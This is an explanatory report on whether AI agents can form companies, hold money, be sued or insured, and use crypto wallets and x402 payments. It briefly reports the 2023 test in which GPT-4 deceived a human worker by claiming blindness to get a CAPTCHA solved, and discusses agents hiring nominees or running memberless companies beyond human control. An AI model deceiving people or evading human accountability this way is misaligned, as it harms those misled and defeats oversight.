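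In May, Meow added company formation. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) describes a single conversation in which the AI agent guides its operator through forming an LLC or another type of company in any US state, opening the account, getting a card and sending the first invoice. The operator, not the agent, owns the company.

The operator also decides how much the AI agent can do. By default, the agent cannot send money on its own. The operator can turn wires and ordinary bank transfers on or off, cap each payment and set a daily limit. The operator must open a secure link for some actions. Archetype says the settings range from human approval to full autonomy. Even then, the operator can change the settings later, and Meow or the bank can presumably freeze the account.

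Meow's descriptions of these safeguards are not entirely consistent. Arvanaghi said the model never sees the customer's account number. Ten days later, Crawford (2026), in *Form Your LLC in Claude*, described a setup that showed the account number in the chat, where the model could presumably read it.

*Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (Crawford, 2026) argues that an operator with several AI agents should now give each its own company, because forming a company takes about fifteen minutes. Separate companies make bookkeeping easier, and Arvanaghi adds that they limit the damage when a project goes wrong. They don't make the agents more independent, because an operator with ten agents and ten LLCs would normally be the responsible party for all ten.

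### A company with no human members

Could the human set up the company and then leave? Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that this is possible under existing US law. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, saw that Bitcoin let software do business without a bank, and proposed a company without members as its legal form. The construction has four steps:

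1. A human forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The human adopts an operating agreement, the private document that governs an LLC, under which the company acts as a particular program decides.
3. The human transfers the program and any other assets to the company.
4. The human resigns as a member, and under the agreement the company continues without any.

The company would then own the AI agent that runs it. The agent would control a legal person, the company, though it would still not be a legal person itself.

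The second step depends on a general point about contracts. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, argues that an agreement can give legal effect to whatever state an algorithm is in. An operating agreement could provide that the company accepts a repair job whenever the program outputs "accept", even if no human knows about the job. In Cambridge Blog's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he compares this to a colleague's pay rise that came from a bulk computer process. The employer had to pay it, though possibly no human knew the exact figure.

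The fourth step is the most doubtful. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act of 2006, a model law that many states have followed, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI regulation, disagreed in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), arguing that LLC statutes do not allow a company to continue permanently without members and that courts would not interpret them as allowing it.

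In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) responds to the prediction that courts would block such companies because the idea is too unfamiliar, judges fear robots or law exists to promote human rights. He thinks courts have less room to do this than his critics suppose. In a shorter piece for Oxford's law faculty, Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with no members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, and so never act. He adds that US states generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs, so one permissive state might be enough.

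Scherer has the better argument about a company with no members, at least in Ohio, Manfred's home state. Under Section 1706.47 of the Ohio Revised Code, an LLC dissolves 90 days after its last member leaves. In some cases a substitute member can save it, but the company is then no longer memberless. Bayern is more persuasive about companies whose members have no power, because owners are generally free not to intervene in a business.

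Even if Bayern is right about company law, the tax rules create another problem. A company must tell the IRS within 60 days if its responsible party changes, and a company whose only member has left may have no human to name. Powerless members wouldn't solve this, because the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* excludes people who are entitled to a company's property but have no authority to manage it, such as a child who is a beneficiary. The company might legally exist but be unable to complete its tax paperwork truthfully, and it would have similar trouble with a bank.

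Lynn LoPucki, another US law professor, accepted that Bayern's construction works and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to punish is an advantage. A company would give the software an identity to hide behind while it traded and built up wealth. He doubted that any one government could prevent this, because companies can move to another jurisdiction, states compete for their registration fees, and US authorities often don't know who controls the companies they register.

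The last of these points is still strong, since most US companies no longer report their owners to the Treasury. But a company needs more than a registration certificate to open a bank account. LoPucki's scenario is most plausible for a company that lies about its controller or keeps its money outside banks.

Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network raises similar concerns in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025). He writes that companies without humans may already exist, because few countries publish who ultimately owns companies and perhaps nobody checks. He would require at least one human, preferably a local resident, to accept liability for each company, with an identity check at formation and whenever ownership changes. The UK already does part of this by requiring companies to have at least one human director and, since November 2025, requiring new directors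 to verify their identity.

### Wyoming's laws for blockchain organisations

Some US states have company laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that make decisions and hold funds through blockchain programs called smart contracts. Wyoming passed the first in 2021. Its law let founders choose an "algorithmically managed" LLC, run by a smart contract, as long as someone could update the contract. A 2022 amendment gave management to the members, either alone or together with smart contracts.

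This is less radical than Bayern's proposal because a Wyoming DAO still has members. The 2021 law also dissolves a DAO that takes no action for a year. A separate Wyoming law for nonprofit DAOs, in force since 2024, requires at least 100 members. An AI agent could help run either kind of organisation, and might control a wallet that holds membership tokens, but a legal member has to be a person.

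DAOs have the same practical difficulties as Manfred's company. BlockEden.xyz attributes the slow take-up of Wyoming's law partly to uncertainty about who signs the bank's forms and who answers its questions about money laundering. A US court treated Ooki DAO as a "person" in 2023, but it did so to hold the DAO liable in a case brought by a financial regulator.

### People who sign or lend their names

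Companies routinely and lawfully hire people to handle paperwork, such as a lawyer to file their articles or an accountant to prepare their tax returns. The IRS lets a company authorise a third party to answer questions about its application for a tax number and to receive the number, although the company must still name its real responsible party. AI Village similarly gave its AI agents an organiser's details for identity checks.

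A nominee acts for a company in name, with little or no control over it. Using one can also be lawful, and the IRS recognises that companies sometimes do so when they register with a state. But a nominee cannot apply for a tax number, and the company must identify its real responsible party before it applies. The State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* adds that whoever signs the application must have authority to bind the company.

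A form that names a person is truthful only if that person has the power the form attributes to them. Suppose a woman owns an LLC, lets an AI agent run it, and can dismiss the agent or empty the account whenever she likes. She can truthfully name herself as the responsible party even if she rarely looks at the books. If someone instead pays her $500 to use her name and she has no say over the money, the form is false. The IRS warns of penalties for false information, and knowingly deceiving a bank to get an account can be a crime.

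Nominee rules are normally meant to reveal another human, such as a drug trafficker who uses a cousin's name. If an AI agent truly controls a company alone, there is no other human to reveal, so removing the nominee's name from the form would leave it blank. A human would have to take real control of the company before anyone could complete the form honestly.

An AI agent might also try to hire a stand-in itself. Knobel cites a 2023 test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to be blind. He suggests that an agent could similarly hire a nominee to open a company in person. The stand-in would be working for the agent's operator or, if the agent has no operator, would have no employer to sue for unpaid wages.

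The stand-in may also take on more responsibility than they expect. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, someone who signs a contract for a principal, knowing that the principal cannot make contracts, generally becomes a party to it. A person who knowingly signed the $200 repair contract for an AI agent with no operator would therefore owe the shop owner a working checkout page. That person would also own the $200, and if they kept it, the AI agent could not sue for it.

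### Where each route leads

None of these routes reaches the fifth arrangement, in which the AI agent itself would be a legal owner. They differ mainly in whether a human keeps the power to decide. A company can reach the third arrangement in practice if its owner stops taking part, but the owner could resume at any time, a possibility that only Bayern's construction tries to remove.

| Route | Human who must still be named | Arrangement reached |
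|---|---|---|
| Manfred's Aineko LLC | A responsible party, probably Conder | Probably 2, though ClawBank's description fits 3 |
| Company and account through Meow | The operator or another human in control | 2, moving towards 3 if the operator allows full autonomy and stops checking |
| Bayern's LLC with no members | A founder, who then leaves | 3, if courts accept it and it can satisfy the IRS and a bank |
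| Wyoming DAO | Members, and someone to deal with the IRS and the bank | 2, or 3 in practice if the members are passive |
| Person who openly signs or opens an account | That person, or the operator they represent | 1, or 2 if the account belongs to a company |
| Nominee with no real control | The true controller, whom the arrangement hides | 1 or 3 in practice, but based on false statements |

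## Who pays when an AI agent causes a loss, and can it be insured?

Suppose a cosmetics company hires a small sourcing business to buy 10,000 glass jars for a new face cream. The business leaves the purchase to its AI agent, which orders 50 ml jars instead of 30 ml ones. The jars don't fit the boxes, a retailer cancels its order, and the cosmetics company loses $200,000.

The company can't sue the AI agent, so it has to pursue a legal person instead. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) lists the user, the developer and the platform operator as candidates. In this example, the cosmetics company is the client and the sourcing business is the operator.

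### Whom the client can sue

The client's best claim is against the operator for breach of contract, since the AI agent's mistake does not excuse the operator from supplying the right jars. Contract law generally allows a claim for lost profits if the operator could have foreseen them when it took the job, so it helps if the client mentioned the launch. However, many service contracts limit damages to the fee, so if the operator charged $500, the client might get only $500 back.

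The client could also argue that the operator was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. Under a well-known US test, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, an operator is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. If the AI agent has a 1% chance of making a $200,000 mistake, the expected loss is $2,000, so failing to pay someone $100 to check the order would be negligent.

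Blycha and colleagues apply similar reasoning to company directors. They say directors should not approve an AI agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke that authority. They argue that a director can be at fault even for AI agents that staff use without permission, because directors ought to know that this happens.

A negligence claim may not help this client much, because many US states restrict such claims for purely financial losses, particularly between parties to a contract. It would be more useful to a shopper who cut her hand on a badly made jar and had no contract with the operator.

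The operator may in turn blame the AI model's developer, but the developer's terms usually protect it. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so an operator that spent $3,000 in that period could recover at most $3,000 from OpenAI. Large companies often accept such terms too, because only a few developers sell the most capable models.

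That cap does not bind the client, which has no contract with the developer. Under US product liability law, people can often claim against the maker of a defective product without proving that it was careless. But these claims generally cover injury and property damage rather than lost profits, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and AI systems. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Blycha and colleagues note that a court judging whether a product is defective also considers its ability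 to keep learning after release.

The directive still would not help the cosmetics company. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data, with exceptions for business use. The law professor Andrea Bertolini, quoted by CSIS, argues that the reform keeps the limitations that made the original 1985 directive largely ineffective. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

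Developers may also owe a duty of care to strangers. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks by its models, including a July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing these models without adequate safeguards. The case may clarify what precautions a developer must take, but it concerns hacking, which is very different from an agent ordering the wrong jars.

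The operator will also want back the money it paid for the jars. If the supplier sent what the AI agent ordered, it has done nothing wrong. As with any shared login, the operator's bank will probably treat the payment as authorised. US consumer rules on unauthorised transfers don't cover business accounts. For a business wire transfer, the customer generally bears the loss if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. An AI agent using the operator's credentials would pass that procedure.

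### An AI agent with $5,000

Suppose the law changed so that the client could sue the AI agent itself, and the agent had $5,000 in its wallet and no operator behind it. The client could recover at most 2.5% of its loss. Someone who cannot pay what a court awards is "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that having few assets also changes how people behave before anything goes wrong.

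The AI agent has a 1% chance of causing a $200,000 loss, but can lose only what is in its wallet:

$$\text{Expected harm to the client} = 0.01 \times \$200{,}000 = \$2{,}000$$

$$\text{Expected loss to the AI agent} = 0.01 \times \$5{,}000 = \$50$$

A precaution that removed the risk would be worth buying at any price below $2,000. An AI agent that considered only its own money would pay at most $50, so it would skip the $100 check and any other precaution that cost between $50 and $2,000. It would need more than $10,000 at stake to buy the check, and $200,000 to buy every worthwhile precaution.

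Shavell's argument also applies to the choice of jobs. If the AI agent expects to make $400 from the jar order, it will accept, because that is more than its own $50 risk. An actor that had to pay for the whole loss would refuse the job or take precautions.

The AI agent also has little reason to buy insurance. A policy that covered the whole $200,000 would cost at least $2,000 on average, but would reduce the agent's own expected losses by only $50. Most of the benefit would go to the client.

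These calculations assume that the AI agent cares about keeping its money. If it doesn't, even a $200,000 balance would not make it more careful, though its training or the risk of losing future customers after a ruined launch might. If nobody could force the agent to hand over the money, its expected loss from a lawsuit would be zero.

Companies and people can also lack the money to pay a court judgment. An operator could give each AI agent its own LLC and leave only $5,000 in each, though people would still be liable for their own negligence. A human freelancer may also have only $5,000, but a court can often order her to pay from future wages.

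### Why ordinary policies are dropping AI

Insurance could pay the client even if the operator had few assets. Most business policies written before generative AI do not mention it, so they may cover losses from AI even though the insurer did not charge for that risk. Insurers call this "silent" cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from silent cover.

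US insurers are now removing some of this cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies from January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
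- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work.

ISO's definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code (Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*), so it clearly includes an AI agent built on a language model. Even a builder who used AI for just one estimate could lose cover if that estimate contributed to a claim (Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

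According to the same article, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, with 2,369 already in force. CSIS reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. Insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. In July, ISO's parent company, Verisk, confirmed that it was also working on exclusions for AI agents.

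The ISO exclusions would make little difference to the jar order, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and damage, and the client lost money when a retailer cancelled. The operator would need professional liability (errors and omissions) insurance, which covers financial losses caused by mistakes in its work. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for those policies, which removes cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the operator could lose its cover because the client's lawyer mentioned the AI agent in the complaint.

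Insurers worry most that one fault could cause thousands of losses at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera that approves an entire run of defective products. Insurance normally relies on most customers not having a loss at the same time. Three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. If a popular model confused jar sizes for 1,000 operators, all of them could claim at once.

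Insurance for AI agents is also hard to price. CSIS points out that false statements by AI systems have led to losses as small as the C$812 that Air Canada had to pay and claims as large as the $110 million sought in a defamation case against Google. Insurers often cannot see which models their customers use or how carefully those customers supervise them. Past claims also become less useful for setting prices as the technology changes. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months.

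Some of the warnings come from people with an interest in selling AI insurance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells it, although researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and several universities co-wrote the report. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some industry figures consider such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign.

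The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey also think the concern is exaggerated. According to CSIS's summary, they argue that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies and that a specialist market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. The payments are weak evidence about future coverage, since many are made under policies without the new exclusions. The comparison with cyber insurance is stronger, but that market took about 20 years to mature.

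Insurance executives disagree about how hard AI liability is to insure. Chubb chief executive Evan Greenberg believes insurers can handle it as they handled earlier emerging risks (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*), though Chubb is among the insurers that have filed for exclusions. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

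### What specialist insurers sell

Several companies sell insurance policies written for AI. These insurers differ in which failures trigger a payout and in how closely they examine the system before offering coverage.

| Seller | What triggers payment | Checks on the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | A claim against the customer over an AI error or an AI agent's mistake | Technical review of each system |
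| AIUC | Harm that an AI agent causes | Certification under the AIUC-1 standard, with outside tests every quarter |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Performance below an agreed accuracy or error rate | Agreement on the measure and target before cover starts |
| Testudo | A legal claim over generative AI, made during the policy period | No lengthy audit |

According to Fortune (2025), AIUC's auditors try to make an AI agent fail, invent facts, leak data or act dangerously, and the price of insurance reflects how safe the agent proves to be.

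Coverage limits are high enough for a small operator. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and $5 million per model, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* gives an example similar to the jar order. A procurement firm's AI agent falls below an agreed accuracy rate and orders from the wrong suppliers, and the policy covers clients' claims for their extra costs. But a policy with this trigger might not cover a single expensive mistake. If the agreed rate were 98% and the agent got one order in 200 wrong, its accuracy would still be 99.5%, even if that order ruined a launch.

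Some operators may also not qualify for insurance. An addition to AXA XL's cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models, but not users of services such as ChatGPT. According to Big I, Testudo planned before its launch to cover companies that use other firms' AI systems, but not developers that customise a model for a particular product. An operator that builds an AI agent on another company's model could have trouble getting either policy.

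### Can an AI agent be the insured?

None of these sellers offers a policy to an AI agent itself. Armilla sells to companies that build and deploy AI. Trout and colleagues say the businesses that need cover are AI agent developers, the companies that deploy the agents, and the suppliers of the underlying models.

An AI agent could not be the policyholder under current law, because it cannot enter into a contract or legally owe the money that liability insurance would pay. A policy can still name an AI agent as the system it covers, much as a motor policy names a van but insures its owner or driver.

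If an AI agent uses its operator's accounts, the operator can buy insurance. A company that uses an AI agent to run its business can buy it too. A company in which no human makes decisions could in principle be insured, but some insurers already ask how customers supervise their AI systems, and this company would have no human supervision to describe. If an AI agent has its own wallet and no operator, there is nobody to insure.

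An operator with a cyber or technology policy should check how it defines "user", because coverage under some of these policies depends on that definition. CSIS warns that if the word means only employees and contractors, the policy might not cover what a rogue AI agent does.

### Which work requires insurance

Business customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove that they have insurance. Armilla, which profits from demand for AI insurance, says that large US companies now also ask for it by name in their purchasing terms. Buyers have good reason to ask for it if a supplier's ordinary policy excludes AI. An uninsured AI agent could lose a contract before anyone looks at its work.

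Commercial landlords usually require tenants to carry liability insurance, so an AI agent that wanted to open a shop would need an insured person or company to sign the lease. Some marketplaces also require liability insurance. Amazon, for example, asks US sellers for at least $1 million of cover once their sales pass $10,000 in a month.

Freelance platforms generally do not require insurance for small online jobs such as a logo or a minor website repair, and many human freelancers work without it. None of the AI agents in the trials described earlier reported losing a job for lack of insurance. They ran into other obstacles long before anyone might have asked for a policy.

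Lack of insurance is therefore unlikely to be what stops an AI agent from earning its first $200. Insurance matters more as contracts get larger, or if the agent wants to sell physical goods or rent premises. Even a cheap policy would be a noticeable cost for a small operator. If the operator makes $85 profit per repair, a $340 annual premium would use up the profit from four repairs.

### Escrow, bonds, pooled funds and compulsory insurance

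Escrow is the simplest protection for small jobs. The client pays a third party, who releases the money once the client approves the work. On the $200 checkout repair, this protects the shop owner's whole payment, and the AI agent needs no assets of its own. It also protects the worker if the client has deposited the money, which many clients on Tenner's task market apparently had not done. For the jar order, escrow might return the operator's fee and the price of the jars, but it would not replace the $200,000 lost on the launch.

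A bond puts more money at risk. The operator could deposit cash that the client can claim if the job goes wrong, or pay a company called a surety to guarantee a fixed sum. California requires licensed building contractors to have a $25,000 bond. A cash deposit of that size would cover only an eighth of the client's loss, but it would raise the AI agent's expected loss from $50 to $250, enough to make the $100 check worthwhile. But an AI agent with $5,000 could not afford the deposit. A surety normally expects the buyer of the bond to repay any claim it pays, so it would want the buyer to be a legal person with assets.

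With a pooled fund, many operators pay a levy and the fund compensates anyone their AI agents harm. At a 1% chance of a $200,000 loss, the levy would have to average $2,000 per order. The client would get its money even if the AI agent had no operator left to sue. But if everyone paid the same levy, no operator would save anything by buying the $100 check. A fault in a widely used model could also empty the fund.

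Proposals for much larger pools try to address that last problem. Trout and colleagues suggest that developers of the most advanced models could insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. CSIS favours a system like the one for US nuclear power, in which each company carries its own insurance, the industry shares larger losses and the government backs both. These proposals are for catastrophes, so a cosmetics company with unusable jars would still need an ordinary policy or a solvent operator.

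Compulsory insurance is the most direct answer to Shavell's problem, because it forces the AI agent's operator to pay for risks that would otherwise fall on others. Without the check, an insurer would have to charge at least $2,000 to cover the jar order. If the check removed the risk, the premium could fall almost to zero, so the operator would spend $100 on the check to save nearly $2,000. Almost every US state requires drivers to have insurance or otherwise prove that they can pay. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance.

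This works only if the insurer can verify that someone makes the check. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent because insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than making customers improve their security, according to research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff cited by CSIS. CSIS proposes that licensed organisations test AI systems, an idea developed by the nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored CSIS's research. Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot from July 2027.

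If insurers kept excluding AI, a government requirement to carry insurance would amount to a ban for many operators. Strict liability would make an operator pay for harm even if it had been careful. Blycha and colleagues argue that without a way to manage and insure the risk, such a rule would discourage people from using AI agents at all.

An AI agent with no operator could ignore an insurance requirement. A government would have to enforce it through businesses that the agent depends on, for example by making marketplaces and hosting companies ask for proof of cover. Some proposals for giving AI agents legal status would require assets or insurance at registration instead.

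## Do crypto wallets and stablecoins get around the barriers?

On 9 March 2026 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the US crypto exchange Coinbase, predicted on X that more AI agents than humans would very soon be making transactions. *When AI agents start making payments* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes his reason: "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet." Banks must verify their customers' identities, as FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026) explains, while anyone can generate a wallet anonymously. In another post, quoted in PYMNTS's *Coinbase CEO Criticizes Crypto Firms' AI Pivots*, Armstrong added that AI agents "can't wait three days for a wire".

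Armstrong's company, Coinbase, sells the product he recommends. A month earlier, it had launched Agentic Wallets, a wallet service for AI agents. In the launch announcement, *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Reppel and Nickerson (2026) argued that an AI agent can identify a paid service it needs but then has to wait for a human to pay. Armstrong is right about banks and nearly right about wallets, but "own" is the wrong word because an AI agent can control a wallet but cannot have legal title to what is in it.

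### Who holds the key?

A crypto wallet starts as a random number. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, software picks a private key $k$ from about $10^{77}$ possibilities and calculates a public key

$$P = kG$$

where $G$ is a fixed point on a curve that all users share, and $kG$ means adding $G$ to itself $k$ times under the curve's own rules. Calculating $P$ from $k$ takes a fraction of a second, but there is no publicly known practical way to work back from $P$ to $k$. The wallet's address is a shortened fingerprint of $P$. A computer can do all of this offline, so there is no application for anyone to refuse.

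Control of the money depends on who can use the wallet's private key. In the simplest design, the key is in a file on the AI agent's server. The operator can read the file, so she and the agent can both spend the money. *Wallet setup*, part of the documentation for Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched, warns that any system with access to the agent's prompt history might also be able to extract the key. A thief who did so could empty the wallet, and the loss would be permanent. Even if the operator deleted her own copy of the key, she could not prove that she had.

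A wallet company can hold the key instead. Agentic Wallets keep it in secure hardware at Coinbase, and it is never exposed to the AI model. The operator logs in with an email address and a one-time code, then limits how much the agent can spend per payment and per session. Coinbase's *FAQ* gives examples of $0.05 per payment and $5 per session, and says that AI agents can't change the limits. Coinbase also checks every transfer against US sanctions lists and blocks any that match.

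Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes the wallet as a "self-custody wallet controlled by the agent", but the *FAQ* says the human user controls it. In practice, whoever can read the login emails controls the wallet. Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC and offers a similar wallet, warns users never to give an AI agent unrestricted access to their email, because anyone with the login code can change the spending limits.

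Coinbase's *Authenticating with the Agentic Wallet* lets an AI agent sign in by itself if it can access email, and otherwise tells it to "ask your human" for the login code. An AI agent with its own mailbox could presumably have an Agentic Wallet that no human can log in to, though Coinbase could still block its transfers.

In the third design, secure hardware generates the key and uses it only on the instructions of one particular program. Xu explains that the hardware can also prove which program is running and that the key has not leaked. This comes closest to giving an AI agent sole control, but if the program accepts updates from the operator, she can add an instruction to send her all the money. The hardware can also fail to protect the key. In October 2025 researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD secure hardware with equipment costing under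 $1,000, although they needed physical access to the machine.

### A one-cent purchase

x402 takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a status code that the designers of the web reserved decades ago and that websites hardly ever used. Base's *Accepting payments* gives the example of an AI agent that sells market data for $0.01 per request. If another AI agent wants the data, the sale goes like this:

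1. **Request.** The buyer's software asks the seller's server for the data, as a browser asks for a web page.
2. **Price.** The server replies with the 402 code and a quote. According to Fireblocks' *x402 concepts*, the quote states the amount, the token, the blockchain and the address to pay.
3. **Signature.** The buyer's wallet signs a one-time authorisation to pay exactly one cent in USDC, and the buyer's software sends the request again with the signature attached. No money has moved yet.
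4. **Check.** The server passes the authorisation to an intermediary called a facilitator, which checks that the signature is valid.
5. **Settlement.** The server prepares the data and asks the facilitator to submit the payment to the blockchain. One cent moves from the buyer's wallet to the seller's.
6. **Delivery.** The server sends the data and confirms the payment.

In the process described in Coinbase's *How x402 works*, the seller prepares the data before the payment settles, so the seller can waste a little work if the buyer's wallet is empty. The buyer pays before seeing the data and has no automatic right to a refund if the data is wrong.

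The facilitator has less power than a bank. Cloudflare explains that it never holds the money and that it can't change the amount because the buyer's signature would no longer match. Anyone can run a facilitator. But a facilitator can refuse to process a payment. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* describes how the company's own service declines payments involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses.

The service also solves the problem of fees on tiny payments. The $0.30 minimum card fee that Xu cites would be 30 times the price of the data. Coinbase charges nothing for a seller's first 1,000 blockchain transactions each month and $0.001 for each one after that, a tenth of the data's price. Sellers can lower the fee per payment further by settling thousands of payments in one transaction.

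### What crypto changes about each barrier

| Barrier | What crypto does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Removes it | Software can generate its own key |
| Getting dollars into a bank | Moves it | An exchange checks identity before it pays out |
| Legal title | Leaves it | A key gives control, and only a legal person can own the tokens |
| Enforcing a contract | Removes a small part | A program can hold the payment and release it if the work passes a test |
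| Insurance | Leaves it | An insurer still needs a legal person as its customer |
| Tax | Leaves it | The operator owes tax on income in any currency |
| Website bans | Mostly leaves it | Sites that sell through x402 welcome software, but others can still block it |
| Finding customers | Mostly leaves it | Few ordinary customers pay in crypto |

Someone who holds crypto in a wallet can avoid identity checks until they use an off-ramp, a service that exchanges crypto for ordinary money in a bank account. US law treats crypto exchanges as money services businesses, which must register with the Treasury and guard against money laundering. If the AI agent that repaired the checkout page has no operator and tries to exchange $200 in USDC for dollars, an exchange will ask for the same identity details as a bank. The exchange also needs a bank account to send the dollars to, which the agent can't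 open.

A person could buy the tokens from the AI agent for cash, but doing this as a business without registering is a federal crime. The customer may also have to go through the checks. A shop owner with no crypto would first have to open an account at an exchange, which is a lot of trouble for a $200 repair.

A blockchain registry for AI agents can show which software signed a message and what other users thought of its work, but an exchange's know-your-customer check has to identify a legal person. FinTech Weekly's *AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026) therefore overstates what such a registry does by equating it with that check.

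Crypto can help more with contracts. Xu proposes that a smart contract hold the customer's money and pay the AI agent automatically once the agent proves it has done the job. The shop owner could lock up $200 and have a program attempt a test purchase, releasing the money if the purchase goes through. This would protect both sides without a court, even if the AI agent had no operator. But the test would not detect whether the repair had left customers' card numbers exposed. If the page failed again a week later, the agent would already have the money, and the smart contract could not award compensation for lost sales.

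Xu also suggests that AI agents put up their reputations as security, so that a record of bad work would lose them future business. That might deter an agent with a long and valuable history, but one with little history could generate a new key and start again. The customer would not get any money in either case.

Paying in crypto can add tax paperwork. US tax rules generally treat spending a token as selling it. The gain on a stablecoin is close to zero, but if an AI agent paid for its server with a token that had risen tenfold in value, its operator could owe a lot of tax.

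x402 gives some websites a reason to let software in. Cloudflare points out that an AI agent normally needs an account, a payment method and an access key before it can buy an online service, and x402 replaces all of these with a payment. A small charge could also discourage spam, though one cent may be too little. At that price, the 2,797 emails that Bottleneck Labs' seven AI agents sent would have cost $27.97 in total. Sites such as Upwork and eBay have not offered to waive their rules on automation in exchange for a cent.

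Coinbase's directory of x402 services, the Bazaar, is meant to help sellers find customers. It lists a service only after Coinbase's facilitator has settled a payment for it, so a new seller needs one sale before buyers can find it there. The seller could presumably get listed by buying from itself for a cent, but it would still have to attract real customers.

### The issuer can freeze the money

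An AI agent that holds USDC depends on Circle as well. The program that runs USDC on the blockchain includes a list of blocked addresses. If Circle adds the agent's address, the program will not move the agent's tokens, even with a valid signature. Circle froze about $75,000 in USDC this way in August 2022, after the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where crypto came from.

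The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025 and takes effect by 18 January 2027, makes such a power compulsory. Companies that issue dollar stablecoins in the US will have to be technically able to freeze, seize or destroy tokens when a lawful order requires it. The act also treats issuers as financial institutions under the main US anti-money-laundering law, so they must identify the customers who hold accounts with them. They must back every token with a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt.

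An AI agent doesn't need an account with Circle to receive USDC from someone else, so Armstrong's main point still holds under the act. The agent would need an account to redeem the tokens directly for dollars. If Circle froze the wallet by mistake, a human operator could send documents or sue, but an agent without an operator could do little more than write to Circle.

An AI agent could avoid the risk of an issuer freezing its funds by holding bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer. But its savings might then lose a third of their value in a month, and x402 sellers most commonly take USDC.

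### Truth Terminal's fortune

The best-known AI with a crypto fortune is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey created to post on X. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. An anonymous developer later launched a token called GOAT, inspired by a joke religion that Truth Terminal was promoting. The chatbot promoted the token too, and GOAT's market value passed $400 million, according to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*.

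Other people then sent it tokens of their own. CryptoRank (2025) reported that by January 2025 it held more than 500 kinds, worth $43 million on paper. Much of that value could not have been turned into cash, because selling a large holding of an obscure token would have sharply lowered its price.

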